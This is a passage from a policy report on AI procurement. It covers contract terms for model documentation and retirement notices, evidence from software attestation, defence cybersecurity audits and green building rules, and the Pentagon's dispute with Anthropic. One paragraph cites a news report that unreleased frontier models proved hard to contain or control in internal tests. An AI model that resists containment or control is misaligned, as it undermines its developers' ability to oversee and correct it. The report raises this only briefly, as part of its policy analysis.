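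Providers worry that testers are hard to tell apart from attackers and that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. A buyer can agree to test on set dates, stay below a set number of queries, and publish failure rates without the questions that caused the failures.

#### Flow-down through intermediaries

*Flow-down* means that the direct supplier must impose a term on its own suppliers. Terms often flow down only in the provider's favour. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows three software agreements that bind the customer to Anthropic's commercial terms, including any later changes, without giving the customer any right to Anthropic's documents.

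A vendor's good intentions may not help. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor can't pass a confidential audit report to its own customers, and those customers can't enforce the vendor's contract with OpenAI. So the hospital needs the vendor to obtain permission:

> The supplier will obtain the model provider's written permission to share the documents in Schedule B. The supplier will forward the provider's notices, unedited, within two business days, and will give the same notice of its own decisions to withdraw a model.

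The last part matters because intermediaries set their own retirement dates. On its *Scheduled for Retirement* page, the German IT company T-Systems says it will end access to Claude Sonnet 5 on November 30, 2026, although Anthropic will keep the model until at least June 30, 2027. Heroku, which hosts applications, kept Claude Sonnet 4 until October 7, almost four months after Anthropic dropped it from its own service.

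If the provider refuses permission, the vendor should supply proof of the request and the refusal, together with more of its own tests.

#### Remedies short of termination

Ending the contract over a late system card would hurt the hospital more than the missing card does, and the vendor knows this. The hospital needs smaller penalties that it would actually use:

> While a required document is missing or inaccurate, the customer may, after five business days' notice, (a) withhold the agreed share of the fee, (b) refuse the new version, (c) suspend the affected use without paying for it, or (d) commission a replacement test at the supplier's expense, up to $10,000.

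Vendors tend to resist cash penalties for late documentation. Acceptable substitutes are a credit against the next invoice or a ban on adding users until the document arrives. A buyer can refuse a new model version only while the old one is still available.

### A retirement timetable

Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, which gave them 61 days' notice. Anthropic's six notices since December 2025 gave 60 to 62 days, while the five before that gave 63 to 189.

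Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic emails its own customers, so the vendor gets the notice on the first day but the hospital doesn't. The first pair of columns below is for a contract without the terms above. In the second pair, the vendor must forward the notice within two business days, the hospital reads the documents while it runs its tests, and its safety committee has already reserved a date. The other durations are illustrative.

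| Step | Days, ordinary contract | Finished | Days, with the terms | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor tells the hospital | 7 | October 7 | 2 | October 2 |
| Vendor adapts the assistant, repeats its tests and updates the documents | 21 | October 28 | 21 | October 23 |
| Hospital reads the documents | 7 | November 4 | 7 | October 30 |
| Hospital reruns its 200 questions | 7 | November 11 | During the reading | October 30 |
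| Safety committee approves | 14 | November 25 | 4 | November 3 |
| Trial on one ward, then all wards | 14 | December 9 | 14 | November 17 |

Under the ordinary contract, the hospital finishes its review nine days after the old model stops working. It is safer to switch the assistant off for those nine days and have nurses look up the protocols themselves than to cut the ward trial to five days or let the committee approve the change by email, as the hospital will be tempted to do. The hospital should therefore keep a procedure ready for nurses to work without the assistant.

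With these contract terms, the hospital has 13 days to spare. But if the new version fails its test and the vendor needs 14 days to fix and retest it, the hospital still misses the deadline by a day, and no contract with the vendor can keep Anthropic's model running past that date.

The hospital can gain more time by starting before the notice. By mid-April, Anthropic had listed September 29 as the earliest date Sonnet 4.5 might retire. The recommended successor, Sonnet 5.5, was harder to prepare for. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates seem to fall a year after release, which would mean Sonnet 5.5 came out on September 28, two days before the notice, so the hospital would probably have found few outside tests of it. Sonnet 5 had been out for about three months, so the vendor could have tested it over the summer and moved to it instead, unless the vendor bought access through T-Systems,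 where Sonnet 5 ended on the same day that Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5.

Some buyers had much less time. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that Copilot would drop Sonnet 4.5 on September 1, a month before Anthropic's own notice. A buyer that heard directly and needed the other 63 days in the ordinary timetable would have finished a month late. GitHub dropped Sonnet 4.6 on the same date but kept it for individual subscribers on annual plans, which suggests that a longer commitment can sometimes secure a longer transition.

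The tests may also need updating. Newer Claude models don't accept custom temperature settings, so a vendor that used one with Sonnet 4.5 can't repeat its old test exactly on them. Zava notes that OpenAI also planned to close its hosted evaluation tools on November 30. The hospital should keep its questions and marking rules in its own files so that it still has them if a provider closes its tools.

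### Signs that a term is failing

A vendor can stop following these terms without any visible effect on the assistant, so someone at the hospital should check compliance every quarter. The quickest check is to compare Schedule A with the model the assistant is using. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by model, so the hospital can ask the vendor for that file. If it contains a model that isn't in Schedule A, the vendor has changed the product without updating the documents.

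The hospital can also check dates to find outdated evidence, for example if the filter changed in May but the newest safety results are from February. A vendor that sends every update on time but always reports "no material changes" may be copying its previous update, so the hospital should ask for the test results behind one of the updates.

The hospital is responsible for reading the reports it requests. The person assigned to the SOC 2 report should be able to name one exception in it and explain what the company did about it. If nobody can, the hospital should give the job to someone who has time for it or stop asking for the report.

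Notices can also go to the wrong person. OpenAI sends them to the email address on the account, and a customer has only five business days to use its right to leave after a harmful update. If the address belongs to a former employee, the right could expire before anyone reads the notice. A shared mailbox that two people check prevents this.

The hospital should also review how it has responded to late documents. If the vendor has missed three deadlines and the hospital has paid every invoice in full, the vendor has little reason to meet the fourth. Withholding $6,250 once, early in the contract, would probably do more to get documents delivered on time than adding a stricter clause at renewal.

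## Whether purchasing conditions change what suppliers do

A supplier can send a hospital every document on time and still sell the same AI assistant it would have sold without the conditions. Purchasing conditions make a product safer only if they lead the supplier to run a test it would have skipped, fix a fault it would have left, or hold back a version it would have released. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with foundation models, but governments have tried similar conditions in software security, defence contracting and construction.

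### Signed forms for secure software

In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required federal agencies to get a signed statement from software producers before using their products, attesting that the producer followed certain secure development practices. OMB took these practices from a published NIST framework. The standard form came out in March 2024. If a producer couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

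OMB withdrew the software security requirement on January 23, 2026, six weeks after it told agencies to collect model cards. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also complained that the policy did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own software. Agencies may still use the form.

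The complaint that the attestation form was a burden is doubtful. Steve Lipner runs SAFECode, a software industry group whose members presumably want less paperwork. Yet he writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find the form "especially burdensome", because a vendor only had to state that it followed the practices. One signature was valid for the whole government. If each agency now writes its own form, vendors will spend more time on paperwork.

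The charge that the process was unproven is harder to answer. Lipner cites no evidence that software became more secure, and his defence of the form suggests why its effect may have been small. He says any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, so signing would not change what it does. The form could only affect companies with weaker programmes, which had to improve, sign falsely, seek an extension or stop selling to the government. It is unclear how many did each, and the form was in use for only 22 months.

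A signed statement about a foundation model would probably achieve less than an equally general one about software. Software producers could at least commit to an established list of practices, but no comparable list exists for how a model should behave.

The withdrawal also shows how easily a government can drop a purchasing rule. The Trump administration had already abandoned a plan to write the attestation into the main federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The requirement therefore rested on memoranda, and OMB cancelled it with a four-paragraph memorandum. OMB's current request for model cards also rests on a memorandum and could be dropped as easily.

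### Outside assessors for defence contractors

The Pentagon's early cybersecurity rules let contractors attest to their own compliance. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but the Pentagon stopped relying on self-attestation alone.

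The Pentagon introduced three levels of assessment. A supplier's own assessment gave it low confidence, a review of the security plan with an interview medium confidence, and an on-site inspection high confidence. It then proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an on-site assessment before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the use of outside auditors. The Pentagon revised the plan and cut the number of audits from 221,286 to 78,085, with the remaining audits for suppliers whose systems hold sensitive information.

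The Pentagon estimated in its draft rule that a company would spend about $14,300 a year on a self-assessment or $37,000 on an outside assessment with certification. The outside assessment therefore adds $22,700 a year for each of the 78,085 suppliers, or about $1.8 billion in total. The estimate for the whole programme was about $4 billion a year, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves.

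CMMC has also been slow. The Pentagon began putting it into contracts in November 2025, six years after the audit, and scheduled the wider use of outside assessments for a year later. Finding enough assessors is a large part of the difficulty. If a certificate lasts three years and one team can complete 25 assessments a year, assessing 78,085 suppliers would take more than 1,000 teams.

The 2019 audit is good evidence against relying on signatures, but there is much less evidence that outside assessment solves the problem. Few suppliers had been assessed when Schoemaker wrote, and an assessor chosen and paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. Schoemaker is more optimistic about purchasing rules in general. He notes that companies often extend government requirements to their commercial business, and that NIST's cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" worldwide. But the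 nine contractors were already subject to purchasing rules when they failed the audit, so wide adoption of a standard doesn't guarantee that companies follow it.

Foundation models would need far fewer assessors, since six providers with four major releases each a year would need 24 evaluations a year. But the work takes rarer skills, and the assessor can't just check whether a control exists, because the same model may answer one question safely and a similar one dangerously. A government that demanded outside tests of every product built on those models would soon be as short of assessors as the Pentagon. For ordinary products, the Pentagon's middle level may be a better approach. The buyer would read the vendor's test report and interview the people who ran the tests.

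### City rules and private green buildings

The best evidence that public buyers can change what private companies do comes from California. LEED is a green building certification that a nonprofit launched in 1998. Some California cities required it for their own new buildings but not for anyone else's. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers in those cities adopted it too.

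One study compared 26 cities that had a green purchasing rule for their own buildings with 180 cities that didn't, using data from 2001 to 2008. It matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, as a measure of green attitudes. For each year that a city had its rule, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for certification than in the matched cities, which was 30% of the average city's total for the whole period. The cities themselves registered 0.56 more buildings a year, or about one for every four extra private registrations.

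Neighbouring cities without a rule of their own also had about 12% more private registrations than their matched cities. This makes the result more convincing, because officials who favoured green buildings when issuing permits could not have affected buildings in the next city.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare changes within the same cities over time. The effect is still positive, but it is statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities. They also leave out California's four largest cities because no comparable cities were available to match them with.

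Simcoe and Toffel argue that green building rules for cities' own projects broke a deadlock. Developers didn't want to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors knew how to build them, and the architects and contractors didn't want to train until there was work. The city projects gave them a reason to train. Cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than the matched cities, although this result was only marginally significant. Simcoe and Toffel also considered other explanations, such as greater awareness of LEED. If awareness had been the cause, the rules should have had more effect in greener cities, and they didn't.

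AI evaluation may be in a similar deadlock. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the capacity to evaluate AI grows when someone requires evaluation and pays for it. They cite a survey in which only 37% of people who considered themselves part of the algorithmic auditing field had ever taken part in an audit. If a few large buyers regularly paid for tests of medical or benefits chatbots, firms would have a reason to train testers, and smaller buyers could then hire them.

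But green building had advantages that AI safety lacks. Certified buildings rented for 3 to 5% more, while the extra design work and documentation for a typical project cost about $30,000. A model provider can charge more for accurate answers, but probably not for making its model less useful to terrorists. Governments also paid for 26% of US construction maintenance and repair, probably a much larger share than they have of the foundation model market. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their results where government purchases are a small part of the market or suppliers gain little directly.

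They also counted registrations, not energy saved. A developer could earn LEED points cheaply by installing bike racks. Similarly, if buyers rewarded certificates, providers might collect more of them without making their models safer. If buyers settle on a scheme too early, it may be hard to replace once suppliers have trained their staff for it.

### Where buyers' influence runs out

The strongest models on sale come from three companies: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If all three refuse a buyer's request, the buyer has to drop it or accept a weaker model. A provider that is short of computing capacity may lose almost no margin by refusing, however much the buyer spends, because it can sell the same capacity to another customer. Buyers will usually do better to demand something that at least one of the three already supplies and then ask the others to match it.

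Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. It said these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. A hospital's contract covers the model it buys, so the hospital has no payment to withhold over an unreleased model that the provider's own engineers are using.

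A customer could ask how the provider controls its internal models, and a very large customer might get an answer. But tougher purchasing conditions could also make the problem worse by giving companies another reason not to sell a model, if selling it requires months of documentation and using it internally requires none. According to Axios, staff were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

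Buyers mostly pay for protection against harm to themselves. Suppose a better safeguard would cost a provider $5 million a year and prevent $50 million in expected harm, mainly by making it harder for criminals to misuse the model. If the provider's 1,000 business customers would suffer 2% of that harm, the safeguard is worth $1 million to them in total, or $1,000 each. No single customer has much reason to ask for it, and even together they would not cover its cost, although society would gain $45 million. Public buyers can take harm to others into account, but a city official choosing a chatbot has little time and no extra budget to do so.

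Purchasing conditions can produce paperwork in place of safety work. OMB made this criticism of the software form, and it could easily become true of AI questionnaires. If 200 customers each send their own questions and each set takes 30 hours to answer, the provider needs 6,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three or four people. The people best able to answer would often otherwise be running tests. A shared questionnaire would take 30 hours once, plus updates. Buyers can also ask for the internal test report itself, which takes the provider less time than writing a new summary and is harder to embellish.

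### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The buyers in the examples above wanted suppliers to be more careful, but in late 2025 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told the company to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary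 Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic defended its proposed limits partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

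The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in which lawful operations the military carries out. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

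Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. Vincent (2026), in an October article for the news site DefenseScoop, notes that the government typically reserves the supply chain label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

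The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

On August 27, the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. The court found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after announcing the ban. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

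On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

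On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request, warning that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor". The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that a rehearing was likely. Even if Anthropic wins, it may not get the work back soon. The Pentagon was due to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

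A buyer can have good reasons to ask for looser safeguards. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A public health agency needs answers about dangerous diseases that a provider might reasonably withhold from the general public.

The Pentagon went much further with Anthropic than making a request or buying from another supplier. An ordinary buyer can withdraw only its own business, so Anthropic could have weighed keeping the restrictions against losing a contract worth up to $200 million. But the government also threatened the company's sales to other agencies and to every defence contractor. Few suppliers could afford to resist that for long, even if they objected to the demand.

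Competition between suppliers can also work against safety. Buyers who want documentation have a stronger case when another provider already supplies it, and Hegseth used the same argument against Anthropic's restrictions. In January 2026 he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

Providers may become less frank as a result. Amodei's explanation of what Claude could not safely do is the kind of information buyers want from a system card. A provider that expects such an admission to cause a dispute with its largest customer may leave it out. GSA's AI clause, with its rules on ideological neutrality, is a milder case of a government using purchases for political ends. A later administration could use the same tools for different ends, so anyone who wants governments to buy AI on safety conditions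 should consider what a hostile official could do with them.

### Purchasing and law

These limits support the case for leaving safety requirements to law. A law can cover models that nobody sells. California's SB 53, for example, already requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A law can also protect people who are not customers, and it applies to every supplier, so a provider can't escape it by turning down a sale. It can set out in advance what companies must do and how they can appeal.

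Courts can order the examination of systems that outsiders could not otherwise inspect. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International was denied access when it tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana used to match people's records. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, civil society groups brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that the city had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional.

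Supporters of purchasing conditions reply that buyers can act sooner. That is clearly true of a single buyer, since the hospital can send its request this week. It is less true of rules for a whole government:

| Measure | Starting point | In use or in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | First draft, March 2026 | October 2026 | 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
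| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Secure software form | Executive order, May 2021 | March 2024 | 34 months |
| CMMC | Audit, 2019 | November 2025 | About 6 years |

Purchasing rules that depend on forms, standards and assessors can take longer than a law. GSA moved quickly partly because it dropped the demands that suppliers said they could not meet. The two state laws were also quick, partly because they require developers to publish information and don't require an outside evaluation.

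The better argument for purchasing conditions is that they can help prepare for legislation. A legislature that wanted to require outside tests now would have few testers to rely on and little experience of which tests are useful. Buyers can try different requirements on a small scale, where a badly written question in one hospital's tender does much less damage than a mistake in a statute would.

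Buyers and funders can also have AI systems audited in places where no law is coming soon. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil are about to get worse. The system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. The audit, published that year, found gaps in data protection and in how the system's predictions fitted into the hospitals' work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, which would benefit their own firm. They found no major funder that does so for AI in the Global South.

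Green building followed roughly this path. Most of the California cities with green building rules first applied them to their own buildings, but seven also imposed requirements on private developers. A statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009. Simcoe and Toffel don't test whether the cities' purchasing led to the state's rules, but by then many more local architects and contractors knew how to comply.
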